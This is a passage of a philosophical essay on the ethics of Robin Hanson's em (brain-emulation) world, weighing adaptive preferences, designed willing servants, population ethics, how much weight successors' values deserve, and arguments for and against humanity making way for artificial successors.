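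Nussbaum's solution to adaptive preferences is a list of things everyone should be able to do, including playing, enjoying nature and taking part in politics. She asks only that people have the opportunity, and accepts that some may still choose to be workaholics. Most ems wouldn't have the opportunity, because an em that stopped working soon couldn't pay for its hardware. By her standard, these ems would lack something important even if they never wanted to stop.

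Hanson also expects ems to spend their youth on experiences planned to make them more productive. If an em became depressed or lovesick, the people in charge might replace it with a version saved before the trouble began instead of trying to cure it. The restored em could honestly report that it was content, because the unhappy version would be gone.

### Willing servants

The best-known story about moulding is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), in which nurses show flowers to babies of the servile Delta caste and then give them electric shocks, so that they will grow up disliking nature and keep to their work. Early ems would have nothing like this in their past. Their world would also run on competition, which Huxley's rulers have abolished. A typical worker in the novel does seven and a half undemanding hours, followed by drugs and games, whereas an em would work longer at something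 difficult and care about doing it well. People who dislike Huxley's world for its shallow pleasures therefore have less reason to dislike the em world, though those who dislike it because a few people decide what everyone else is for might object to em employers for the same reason.

The philosopher Steve Petersen defends creating some willing servants. In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), he imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic that can make almost any kind of person at the push of a button. Some buttons produce ordinary babies, and others produce people who love mathematics unusually strongly or who like nothing better than helping others. The most controversial buttons produce people who take great joy in doing laundry. At each stage, Petersen asks what could make the new button worse than the previous ones.

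Petersen's main argument starts from natural selection, which in the distant future might produce humans who loved mathematics or helping others far more than people do now. Nobody would say that they were less free than we are. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact duplicate of one of these people, and it would be strange if the duplicate were less free just because somebody had designed it. If the duplicate is free, Petersen argues, then being designed to love laundry can't make someone unfree either.

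Immanuel Kant held that people must not use others merely as means. Petersen replies that the launderers would be pursuing their own ends as well as ours, and that if one of them reasoned its way out of loving laundry, making it continue would be wrong. He also considers the objection that such a life would be unfulfilling. John Stuart Mill thought that the higher of two pleasures was the one that people who had experienced both preferred, and a launderer who knew both laundry and Shakespeare might prefer laundry. Petersen's defence doesn't extend to people who would be miserable or would crave dangerous work, and he admits that he sometimes still feels that something about the idea is "ethically fishy".

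Bales objects to what the servants want and to why somebody gave them those wants. He concentrates on servants who have no desires unrelated to serving. All of such a servant's aims derive from another person's. For example, it vacuums because somebody else wants a clean floor. He compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Bales thinks that she lacks self-respect and is not fully self-governing, and that a servant with no other desires would be even worse off in these respects. Chomanski also opposes Petersen in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019). According to Schwitzgebel, Chomanski faults the makers for the vice of manipulativeness.

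Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza share the concern about self-respect. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), they warn that people will be tempted to make servants who cheerfully die for trivial benefits to humans. They recommend that any artificial being with the moral status of a human should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers prefer. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025), Schwitzgebel imagines a being with a mind like a human's that destroys itself to test the temperature of a can of soda. He thinks this would be an affront to its dignity even if it were delighted to do it. He doesn't expect to convince classical utilitarians, because a world full of happy slaves would contain a lot of pleasure and very little suffering.

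Most ems, as Hanson describes them, would not be the kind of servants Bales has in mind. They would want friends, rest and the respect of their colleagues, and an em surgeon might operate because she wanted her patients to live. The first ems would also have had a human childhood in which to explore other values. They would have less chance to do this if companies scanned them as small children and planned the rest of their upbringing, which Hanson thinks companies might want to do.

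Spurs are a harder case. A spur is an em that ends itself after a short task, such as an hour's paperwork. It looks a lot like the soda tester, but it believes that it is only giving up an hour of memories. If that is true, it can end itself and still respect itself, but if it is false, the spur is giving up its life for some paperwork. We can't tell which from its cheerfulness, since it is cheerful only because it believes that it isn't dying.

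### Who could complain?

Suppose an em has a worse life than its makers could have given a different kind of em. It may still be hard to say that they harmed it. If they had copied someone with different talents and wants, a different em would have existed instead. The actual em would never have existed, so as long as its life is worth living, its makers' choice didn't leave it worse off. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*.

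Petersen illustrates the problem with the fairy tale in which a miller's daughter promises her firstborn child to Rumpelstiltskin. Without the promise, she would never have married the king or had that child. If the child would rather live with Rumpelstiltskin than not live at all, the promise seems to have harmed nobody, which is hard to believe. Petersen allows that it might be wrong to make a launderer instead of a sculptor if the sculptor would have a better life. But someone who makes both has simply added another worthwhile life.

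By the same reasoning, people who prevent the em world wrong no em, because no em ever exists to have a complaint. Nobody can owe it to ems to create them, so any moral reason to do so must be that a world with ems would be better, or better for people who already exist. The problem does not excuse mistreating anyone who already exists. A company that destroys a woman's brain without her consent wrongs her, however much her em enjoys life, and an employer who cheats an existing em wrongs that em.

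Bales argues that an act can be wrong even if it leaves no one worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table may do her no harm, but he still shouldn't have done it. Bales also uses an example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child to sell into slavery. Even if the child's life is worth living and the child would not otherwise have existed, almost everyone thinks the couple act wrongly.

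Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that people who create such a being would probably owe it more than they owe a stranger, much as parents owe more to their own children. If they are right, an employer who paid an em barely enough to exist couldn't justify this by saying the em should be grateful to exist at all. This is a reason not to create ems on bad terms, but it doesn't settle whether to create them on good terms.

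### A few rich humans or trillions of ems

If one world can be better than another without being better for anyone in particular, we need a way to compare populations. The *total view* adds up everyone's wellbeing, while the *average view* divides that sum by the number of people. The table below uses invented numbers, in which a life scores zero if it is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Rich humans score 80 each, and modestly happy ems score 10 each.

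| World | Total wellbeing | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion humans at 80 | 0.8 trillion | 80 |
| 5 trillion ems at 10 | 50 trillion | 10 |
| Both of these populations together | 50.8 trillion | about 10.1 |
| 5 trillion ems at −1 | −5 trillion | −1 |

The world of modestly happy ems is more than sixty times as good as the human one on the total view, but far worse on the average view. A problem for the average view is that it also ranks the third world far below the one with only humans, even though the humans live exactly as well in both and the trillions of others in the third world have lives worth living.

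The total view has the opposite problem. If each em scored only 0.2, barely better than nothing, their total would be 1 trillion and the em world would still rank above the human one. Parfit called this kind of result the *Repugnant Conclusion*. The total view also makes the verdict depend on a very fine judgement about em lives. If each em scored −1 instead of 10, the em world would go from far better than the human one to far worse than an empty one. Hanson expects em lives to be good, while Caplan wrote at Econlib that they would be "hard, if not hellish", if ems were conscious at all. Nobody knows how to measure such lives precisely enough to be sure they would score above zero.

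Ems also make it unclear how many lives there are to count. If an em plumber makes a hundred spurs that each last a day, the result on the average view depends on whether we count one life or 101. On the total view, we can partly avoid this question by adding up hours of experience, whoever has them. But then speed matters a great deal, because an em running at a thousand times human speed has a thousand years of experience in one calendar year.

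Caplan asked Hanson to rate several futures from 0 to 10 and published the answers at Econlib (2016). Hanson first said that his values had no bearing on the quality of a book about facts. He then gave a 2 to a future in which humans continue without any AI until they naturally die out. He gave a 5 to one that reaches the em stage and so has a decent chance of continuing further, and said he would lower that to 4.9 if biological humans died out a year later.

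If equal steps on this scale are equally important, Hanson thinks that reaching the em stage matters thirty times as much as whether biological humans survive it. Caplan was appalled and wrote that human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened and that an infinite population of ems wouldn't make up for it. Hanson replied that a loss of 0.1 would be huge because the total value of the future is huge. He also accused Caplan of believing that only creatures made of certain kinds of atoms can be conscious or matter morally. Caplan's reaction probably comes partly from loyalty to humanity, but he also doubts that ems would have any experiences.

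### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

In his other post at Econlib, Caplan asks why "mere simulations" would be conscious. If they wouldn't be, every em in the table should score zero, however convincingly it described its happiness. A reader, Peter Gerdes, replied in the comments that nobody is horrified by artificial arms and legs, and asked why replacing brain cells with chips would be different if the chips did everything the cells do, including producing experience. But Caplan doubts that chips can produce experience. The specialists in Caviola and Saad's survey were more hopeful about brain simulations, but they were giving their judgement rather than test results.

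Under the total view, the ems' expected total can exceed the humans' even if the ems are very unlikely to be conscious. With the numbers in the table, a two per cent chance that they are conscious gives them an expected total of 1 trillion, compared with 0.8 trillion for the humans. Some people will take this as a reason to create ems, and others as a reason to distrust the total view.

Alexander worries that even ems who start out conscious might lose everything that makes consciousness worth having. At Slate Star Codex, he asks readers to imagine a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers want to support their families, and its chief executive wants a yacht. The company replaces them one by one with cheaper machines. Banks that exist only to increase their own value replace the shareholders. Its customers become other automated companies,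 which use the batteries in lorries that carry raw materials. The economy keeps growing, but nobody is left who wants anything from it. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy and associates it with the writer Nick Land.

Alexander fears that the em world would be an early stage of this. Hanson suggests that ems might adjust their minds to suppress sexual desire, but Alexander fears much greater changes to attention and reward. Employers could use the equivalent of a stimulant that acted only on the useful parts of the brain. He thinks that controlling a worker's feelings of reward would be worse than slavery, since a slave can at least want to be somewhere else. Most people might refuse such work, but employers could copy the few who agreed. He sees almost no interesting difference between the result and an economy of machines, and isn't sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious.

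Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accused Alexander of valuing people only for their leisure and found this ironic, since Alexander writes long, careful essays on top of a full-time job as a psychiatrist. Hanson doubted that drugs to stop Alexander's mind wandering would make him much more productive. He argued that people work better when they take breaks, even if they are well motivated, and that wandering minds notice problems and opportunities that a narrow focus would miss. Workers who think only about their task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex can help them do. Hanson expected the em economy to adapt these habits rather than discard them, because they evolved for their usefulness. He gave no long-term assurances, but he couldn't see how thoughtless workers would be the most productive in the early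 em era.

This is a good answer if employers need workers with full lives, but copying may let them do without such workers. Alexander describes a surgeon who sleeps well once, and then the hospital saves a copy. It runs the copy until it tires, deletes it and starts again from the rested version. Giving the copies breaks wouldn't make the hospital more productive, because it can replace each tired copy with a rested one. A spur that exists for an hour may not need friends at work either.

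A reader at Overcoming Bias pointed out that an em that did the same work with ten per cent less computing power could take over a whole industry, so researchers would have a strong incentive to find savings. Daydreaming would survive this search if its benefits justified the computing power it used. But under Hanson's argument, love and curiosity would survive only as long as nobody found a way to get the same results with less computing power.

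The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this kind of danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued that evolution among uploaded minds need not favour anything people value. In one of his scenarios, uploads gradually replace parts of their own minds with standard components that do the same jobs better, until nothing conscious is left. In another, humour, love, art and play die out because minds that work constantly outcompete those that make time for them. People often use such activities to show off their abilities, which may be why the activities evolved, but future minds might find more efficient ways to prove themselves. Societies of this kind could be extremely complex and intelligent without containing anyone whose wellbeing mattered.

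Bostrom didn't claim this was bound to happen, and Hanson may be right that early ems would be recognisably human. But ems would live so fast that even a decline that seemed slow to them might be over before anyone outside noticed it. If the ems did lose the capacity for enjoyment, they would no longer like their lives, and that reason for favouring their world would be gone.

### Should better beings replace humanity?

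*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that if successors would enjoy better lives than humans, humans should make way for them. Shiller starts from the widely shared belief that people shouldn't benefit themselves a little by doing much greater harm to future generations, even if their choice affects who will be born. Most people think, for example, that it is wrong to keep warming the planet for profit, even though many of the people who will suffer from it would never have existed otherwise.

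Shiller argues that people should also greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice. Choices about the distant future mostly determine which people will exist, not how well particular people will live. He argues that in such cases a duty not to lower wellbeing can only be a duty not to choose the worse-off population, and he sees no reason to accept that duty and reject a duty to choose the better-off one. He adds that if harms counted and benefits didn't, almost every large policy would be wrong, since almost all of them eventually harm somebody.

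Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that can do whatever human minds can, including fall in love and feel joy. Their designers could leave out ageing, cruelty and cravings that nothing satisfies. These beings would live better than humans and might need fewer resources, so he concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave them the planet. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could have fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims this would be "the good and decent thing" for humanity to do, but he doesn't claim that anyone has a strict duty to do it or should lose the right to have children.

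Shiller considers the objection that imperfection gives human lives their depth. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right ones by luck. He answers the suggestion that humans could improve themselves instead by saying that human bodies are hard to fix and expensive to maintain. Some people value humanity for the diversity it adds to the world, but he thinks that artificial beings could be more diverse, and that a few small human communities could remain anyway. This last reply weakens his thesis considerably, because humanity would not be extinct if those communities remained, and he would be defending a very unequal division of resources instead.

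He suggests that sceptics could deny that artificial minds would be conscious, or that people could ever know whether they were. He considers this reasonable but risky, since a better understanding of minds might remove the doubt. Sceptics could also insist that humans have irreplaceable value, or that people owe future generations very little.

Shiller's move from harms to benefits is also open to question. Many people think that a future child's misery is a reason not to create it, but that its happiness is no reason to create it. They can accept that a policy's benefits may outweigh its harms without accepting that they should replace one population with a happier one. People who care whether humanity continues would also count its end as an enormous loss, in which case Shiller's principle wouldn't apply, because it covers only improvements that require comparatively little sacrifice from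 those who make them. Shiller attributes this attachment to humanity to the same sort of bias that leads people to favour their own race or sex, but there may be better reasons for it.

Other reasons for creating artificial beings don't require humans to disappear. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that such beings could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after present people had died. Parents usually hope for something similar from their children, but few think they should die early to make room for them.

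Even if Shiller is right, his argument offers little support for the em world. He imagines designers who choose minds for how well they will live, but employers would choose ems for how much they produce. Ems would also start out with most of the human failings he wants to leave behind. Someone who accepted his argument might even have reason to resist the ems if they were likely to use up resources that could have supported much happier beings.

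## How much weight should the values of successors get?

Caring how well successors live is different from giving weight to their values. A doctor can care about a patient's pain without sharing his belief that blood transfusions are sinful. Likewise, someone who judges the future only by present values may still want ems to be happy, because most people today value other people's happiness. She only rejects the idea that the ems' opinion of their world should count in judging how good it is.

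People choosing between futures could follow at least four rules. They could count only the values they hold now, let the residents of each future judge it, or average their own values with those of their successors. They could also defer to successors only if those successors reached their values by reasoning that people today would endorse.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that only two futures are possible. One continues the industrial era and the other belongs to ems.

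| | Industrial future | Em future |
|---|---|---|
| Score by our values | 10 | 2 |
| Score by the ems' values | 3 | 9 |

If only present values count, the industrial future beats the em future by 10 to 2. If each future is judged by its own residents, the industrial future wins by just 10 to 9, assuming that its residents keep our values. We can also average the two sets of values, with weight w on ours and 1 − w on the ems'. The industrial future then scores 10w + 3(1 − w), and the em future scores 2w + 9(1 − w). The em future wins only if w is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

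The rule about reasoning gives no result until we know how the ems got their values. If employers copied people who already had those values, the ems' values get no weight and the rule favours the industrial future. The case is harder if an em starts with a love of work that employers selected for and reasons from it, without error, to a defence of the fourteen-hour day. People today could object only to its starting point, and only by relying on their own values. In such cases the rule is hard to distinguish from counting only present values.

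### Choosing for a later self

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) works out a rule for averaging the values a person holds over a single life. In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She likes some freedom to direct her own work, so conservation suits her better. But she knows police training tends to make people value conformity more. If she joined the police, she would end up liking that job slightly more than she would ever like conservation.

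Pettigrew treats a person as a group made up of her selves at different times, and her present self chooses for all of them. The present self should rely on her own beliefs about what will happen, since every member wants the group to get the facts right. But the others could fairly complain if she considered only what she wanted, so she should use a weighted average of all their values. Suppose Aneri now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5, but would value police work at 10 after training for it. If she ignores her past selves, she should join the police when she gives her present self a weight below 5/7.

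Unlike a simple average, his rule scores each outcome only by the selves who would exist in it. Aneri the police officer would give conservation a low score of 1, but this doesn't count against conservation, because that police officer would never exist if Aneri chose it.

He defends this with a story about a cafeteria with two menus, each starting with a pill that changes the diner's tastes. The first pill makes her love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and she is then served the sorbet. The second makes her hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less, and she is then served the ice cream. Whichever menu she chooses, she will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet. But she should obviously choose the sorbet menu, since she will love what she gets.

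Pettigrew's rule gives the industrial future a score of 10 whatever the weights are, because people now and that future's later residents both rate it 10. The em future scores 2w + 9(1 − w), where w is the weight on our own values. That is never more than 9, so the em future loses even if our values get no weight. It won under the simple average only because that average counted how much ems would dislike an industrial world without ems.

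### Whether a 9 means the same to everyone

All these results assume that the two sets of scores are on the same scale. Decision theorists measure how strongly someone wants an outcome by the risks she would take to get it. They might score her worst outcome 0 and her best 100. If she is indifferent between getting some outcome for sure and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, that outcome scores 70. But the choice of 0 and 100 is arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. We could double all the ems' scores, or add five to each, and describe their preferences just as accurately.

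| Rule | Scores as given | Ems' scores doubled | Five added to ems' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only present values | Industrial wins | Industrial wins | Industrial wins |
| Residents judge | Industrial wins, 10 to 9 | Ems win, 18 to 10 | Ems win, 14 to 10 |
| Simple average | Ems win if w is below 3/7 | Ems win if w is below 3/5 | Ems win if w is below 3/7 |
| Pettigrew's rule | Ems never win | Ems win if w is below 1/2 | Ems win if w is below 1/3 |

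Adding five doesn't change how the two futures compare on the simple average, because both gain equally. It matters when the ems judge only their own future. Pettigrew proves more generally that when a choice affects whose values count, we need to know each scale's zero point as well as the size of its units.

One way to put everyone's values on a common scale is to score each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew rejects this because of people like Michael, who keeps imagining ever worse tortures. Each new worst outcome would raise the scores of outcomes such as eating a lemon ice cream, so Michael would count as valuing the ice cream more just because he had imagined a worse torture.

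The economist John Harsanyi suggested that a person could compare other people's situations by imagining being each of them. Hanson attempts something similar when he advises seeing the em era as its residents would. But the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people often can't imagine being even their own later selves, if an experience such as becoming a parent will change them deeply.

Pettigrew's own solution requires less. After joining the police, Aneri might judge that she values police work more than before, and that the increase equals the difference in value she used to see between two other outcomes. Two comparisons of this kind are enough to put her old and new values on one scale, but she has to remember what it was like to hold the old ones. The first ems might manage this, since they would remember being human. Later ems without those memories could compare their values only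 with those of the previous generation, and small errors would add up over the generations.

### From one life to many generations

A person's successive selves exist one at a time, but an em economy could contain trillions of minds at once. If every mind counted equally, ten billion humans among five trillion ems would have about 0.2 per cent of the total weight, and employers could reduce that share by making more copies. Giving each generation equal weight would prevent copying from reducing their share, but present people would still be one generation among a great many.

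Pettigrew finds a more troubling problem with equal weights even within one life. Suppose a woman can either campaign against an oppressive government or train herself to like it. Her past and present selves score life under the oppression at 2, and her future self would score it at 9 if the training worked. All three would score life after a successful campaign at 4. Learning to like the oppression averages 13/3, slightly more than 4, so under equal weights she should do that instead of campaigning. He calls this conclusion monstrous in some cases.

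His remedy is to let the weights depend on how closely connected the selves are. A self may deserve more weight because it shares many of the present self's memories and beliefs, has similar values, or made sacrifices that benefit the present self. He thinks rationality requires very little here and people have to set most of the weights themselves.

The first ems would share a whole human life with the people scanned to make them. Their remote descendants would share much less, so this approach would give them less weight. But weighting successors by how similar their values are to ours is worrying when the subject is moral progress. For example, a slave-owner in 1750 who gave his successors less weight the more they disagreed with him would have given abolitionists almost none.

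The point about sacrifices also applies to the past. Pettigrew describes Roshni, whose grandmother did years of hard manual work to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling and gave up her own interests to teach Roshni. He thinks Roshni may count her dead grandmother's wish that she go to university. If sacrifices also earn weight between generations, the peasants who drained marshes and cleared fields have some claim on people today. Many of them would have scored both futures in the example very low.

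### Judges who exist only if they win

Ems with these values will exist only if people choose the em future. Counting the ems' approval of that future as a reason to choose it is circular, because the choice would produce the approval.

Governments face a small version of this problem when they nudge people, for example by making one option the default. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge it good for them. But *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains that some nudges lead people into experiences that change their values, and that these people then approve of the nudge only because it changed them.

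Another case from his book suggests how to treat this kind of approval. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait, but nearly everyone thinks she should wait. She would be equally attached to whichever child she had, so her later feelings don't favor either choice, and her present preference for a healthy child is decisive. Similarly, if the residents of both futures would like their own about equally, their approval gives people today little reason to choose one future over the other.

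Some later values do not depend on the choice. Fernando, also from the book, is considering a binding pension scheme that would give a tenth of his payments to charity after he retires. He approves of it now but expects that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children. His values will change whether or not he signs, so his older self has a better claim to be heard than one the decision had created. Pettigrew still thinks Fernando should sign, because his older self's values are so far from his present ones.

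People who would exist in either future are like Fernando's older self. If values are drifting anyway, as Hanson believes, even an industrial future would soon contain people who disagreed with us, and we could consider what they would want without circularity. But ems would like the em world only if there were ems, so their liking it gives us no independent reason to have them.

### Weight as the chance of being right

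The weight w can also represent the probability we assign to our own values being correct. If either our values or the ems' values must be correct, the average is the expected moral value of each future. Someone 80 per cent confident in her own values would give the industrial future 8.6 and the em future 3.4. She should choose the em future only if her confidence fell below 43 per cent.

This reading avoids the circularity, because a moral view can be true even if nobody alive believes it, and creating a trillion ems who held it would not make it more likely to be true. But the reading also removes the main reason for singling out the ems' values. We would have to weigh them against every other moral view, including those of Buddhists, utilitarians and ancient Greeks, and employers selecting for them would not be evidence that they are right.

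The problem of scales also comes up here. If we multiplied the ems' scores by a hundred, the em future would win even for someone 98 per cent sure that the ems were wrong. Pettigrew discusses a solution that the philosopher Jacob Ross proposed for moral theories. Theories that differ on how bad various rights violations are may still match on outcomes with no violations, and two such outcomes are enough to put the theories on a common scale. This works because people construct the theories and know what they imply. It doesn't work for people's feelings, so it would help with the ems only if somebody could state their values as a theory.

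Reading w as a probability also assumes that there are correct values to be uncertain about. A moral realist can readily accept this. An anti-realist would have to treat w as a measure of how much she cares about giving her successors what they want. No discovery could show that she had set it wrongly, though reflection might change her mind. Pettigrew himself doubts that all of a person's values, including her preferences among careers, are estimates of a single true set.

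### Clock time and experienced time

Even people who are ready to defer to their successors may want to know how fast values will change. Suppose, as a toy model, that each 25-year generation keeps 95 per cent of its parents' values. After 40 generations, or a thousand years, about 13 per cent of the original values would survive (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13). Ems running at a thousand times human speed would get through those 40 generations in one calendar year.

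The model is very crude. It treats values as separate items that are equally easy to lose and never return, although Hanson thinks people have returned to forager values after thousands of years of farming. Ems would also multiply by copying adults, so they might not have generations of this kind. The average rate of loss can also mislead. If half of all values were permanent and each generation lost a tenth of the rest, the first generation would still keep 95 per cent, but about 51 per cent would survive all 40 generations. The model also doesn't measure whether the new values would be better or worse.

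Hanson thinks experienced time matters here, not clock time. In his conversation with Mowshowitz, as Lantz paraphrased it, he said that 20,000 years ago the economy took about 250,000 years to double, a few centuries ago it took 1,000 years, and now it takes about 15. People have adapted each time. He didn't expect change to outpace adaptation, because the ability to adapt is one of the limits on the speed of change. Mowshowitz asked who "we" were in this argument, and Hanson answered that he meant whoever dominates the economy. In an em economy, that would exclude nearly all humans.

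Hanson is surely right about the ems, because each generation of them would have as long to think, argue and object as a human generation does. The forum essay *The Subject in Subjective Time* similarly argues that we should add up wellbeing over experienced time, because this better reflects how much experience someone has. If the weight we give successors' values depends on shared memories and beliefs, the date shouldn't matter either.

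But a human who lived through that year would have only a year to understand what was happening, and by its end she would share the world with minds forty generations removed from the people she knew. Clock time also determines how much she can influence. One reader who commented on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* felt much more responsible for the period he could foreseeably affect than for the distant future. Five years of foresight would cover a fifth of a human generation but two hundred generations of ems.

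Another reader there hoped that philosophers would eventually be able to judge which directions of drift are desirable, and thought it worth waiting for this before allowing much drift. That would make it far easier to defer to successors only when they had reasoned well. Hanson told Grace that he expected delay to make little difference in the long run. Lantz reports that Hanson compared the delay to people in 1960 thinking about computers for twenty years before building any more, and said they probably wouldn't have come up with much. The comparison is fair for machines, which engineers can test and replace, but weaker for a change that might remove the people who would notice a mistake.

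### Which resemblances should earn weight

If successors' values get weight because successors are connected to us, we need to know which connections count. An em (an emulation of a human brain) would have no genes, though its mind would be modelled on a brain that genes helped to build. Its culture might start out human and later change until we wouldn't recognise it.

In the conversation with Grace that Lantz paraphrased, Hanson described a series of increasingly abstract values. Someone who loves a song may not mind if people forget it, as long as they still like hip hop. The same person may not mind losing hip hop if people still like music, or losing music if they still enjoy something equally complex and difficult that rewards skill. It bothered Hanson that no principle determines where to stop. Grace replied that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value. This is true, but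 it helps only people who know how abstract the things they value are.

Hanson has the same difficulty in deciding which of his own origins to embrace. In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, he can't bring himself to embrace every accident that shaped him, and he finds no satisfactory principle for embracing some and not others. He is therefore tempted by the opposite extreme of seeing his core self as trying to win at natural selection.

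A reader replied with a choice between two sets of descendants. In one future, your descendants are small, unintelligent rodents that aliens are fond of and carry all over the galaxy. In the other, they are intelligent people, far fewer in number and confined to Earth. The rodents are more successful by the standard of natural selection, but almost everybody would choose the people. So we must care about passing on some traits for reasons other than reproductive success.

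In preferring his extreme, Hanson also confuses what made us with what we are trying to do. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that no brain represented the idea of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, so our ancestors can't have been aiming to win at it. Callard told Hanson on Minds Almost Meeting that evolution can hand down motivations, but that it isn't clear it can hand down purposes, because a purpose is the good that an action is meant to achieve. The lack of a sharp line is also a poor reason to go to an extreme, since people can tell a heap of sand from a single grain without knowing how many grains make a heap.

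*Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* takes a more moderate position, in which descent is a matter of degree. Its author cares how much of his "genes" his successors will carry, and he counts culture as part of those genes. He compares his concern about the values of AIs to mothers' care about whose genes fertilise their eggs. He wouldn't count an AI as a descendant to the extent that its makers had given it whatever values were easiest to install. He would prefer an age of ems to the future he thinks we are heading for. He also notes that Hanson sounds more worried about a world dominated by the Amish and Orthodox Jews than about strange artificial descendants.

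Shared culture is an imperfect reason to give successors' values weight, because successors could inherit the worst parts of it, such as caste and blood feuds, which were common in human history. Most people would give weight only to the parts they approve of, so they would again be judging successors by their own values. Coming from the same process as us is no better a reason, since natural selection also produced parasites.

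Shared ways of reasoning give us grounds to listen to successors who disagree with us. If ems can follow an argument, check it against the facts and admit mistakes, their disagreement is some evidence that we have missed something. That evidence would be stronger if ems with very different starting points came to agree with each other, and weaker if employers copied only those who reached convenient conclusions.

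### Criteria for a worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, host of the podcast The Trajectory, has interviewed researchers and philosophers about what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence beyond the human that deserves to steer the future. Hanson's answer was the title of his episode, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*. He repeated his warning about cultural drift and said that, without a drastic change of course, a more adaptive successor is likely to replace the present world order.

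Adaptability is hard to dispute as a condition for lasting, since a successor that couldn't adapt would soon need replacing. But it fails as a measure of worth, because the rodents that aliens carry around the galaxy in one reader's example would also qualify. That reader suggested requiring intelligence too, and perhaps honesty and kindness.

Other people care most about whether successors have experiences. A reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* tentatively attributed his preference for human successors over artificial ones to the capacity for joy and suffering. Grace told Hanson that a process that had no experiences and only tried to make a number bigger would leave out whatever she cares about. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson replied that makers could cheaply add experience to every AI, and that customers who cared about it would pay for it. Grace doubted that conscious joy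 was so easy to add, and thought buyers might even prefer some machines without it. Hanson also said that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness, which makes it very hard to judge successors by whether they have experiences.

Even if we could establish that a successor can feel joy and suffering, this would show only that its life matters, not that its values deserve weight. A cruel king can suffer as much as anyone, which is a reason to treat him humanely but not to let him rule. Someone choosing a successor to steer the future needs to know how it would treat others and whether it could correct its own mistakes.

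Adaptiveness also matters, even to people who count only present values, because it affects whether a future lasts. In the example, they scored the industrial future at 10 and the em future at 2, as if both were certain to last. Suppose the industrial future might collapse, and they would score a collapse at 0. If they thought it had less than a one in five chance of lasting, its expected score would fall below 2, and they should prefer the ems by their own values. If a collapse would leave behind farming communities with decent lives, they would score it above 0, and the case for the ems would be weaker.

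## Can attachment to human ways of life justify resistance?

People who use any of these rules score the possible futures and pick the best one, but people can be attached to something without thinking it is the best. A man may keep his grandfather's violin even though he knows a newer one would sound better, because he wants that particular violin. The argument from fidelity, by contrast, concerned general values such as leisure and honesty, which somebody else might realise more fully. If people can care about human ways of life as the man cares about his violin, they may have a reason to resist the em future even if it would be better than the present. Shiller, who thinks humans should make way for happier successors, attributes this kind of attachment to bias, but other philosophers have defended it.

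### Keeping what one has

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen was a socialist, but in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) he defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with something more valuable. As Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) explain in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, he thought All Souls, the Oxford college where he worked, shouldn't become better at promoting research if the change would destroy its identity. The college could still change in ways that preserved its identity, such as installing electric light, but not by turning the chapel into a gym.

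Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it. One is *particular* valuing, in which people value something good as the very thing it is. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo carved his David from a unique material, then realised he could destroy it to make an even more beautiful Eve. On Cohen's view, he should keep the David, though someone who cared only about how much beauty the world contains would tell him to make the Eve. "Valuable things command a certain loyalty," Cohen wrote (quoted in McPherson's *Existential Conservatism*, 2019), and people who would give something up for anything slightly better don't properly value it.

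In *personal* valuing, people value something because of its relation to them. A woman may keep her wedding dress when she could exchange it for a finer one, without thinking that anyone else has a reason to want it. If Venice has particular value, ems who succeed humans also have a reason to preserve it, and people could appeal to that reason. But a man's attachment to the dull suburb where he grew up gives ems a reason to preserve it only to the extent that they care about him.

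Cohen also thought that people must accept some things as given rather than try to shape everything to their own purposes, but he said little about this. Michael Oakeshott had described a similar attitude in his essay "On Being Conservative" (1962). He wrote that conservatives are inclined "to use and to enjoy what is available" instead of looking for something else, which is different from worshipping the past. Oakeshott was describing a temperament that some people have, whereas Cohen thought every sane person has it to some degree and tried to explain what justifies it.

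He applied his view to human beings, who he thought were worth preserving both for the kind of value they have and because "they are us". He wouldn't want genetic engineers to remove all of humanity's bad traits, even envy, because those traits are part of a whole that people cherish. The em economy would leave out some of that whole, since employers would copy conscientious people and pass over idle and vain ones. Someone could miss idle, vain people without thinking that idleness and vanity are virtues.

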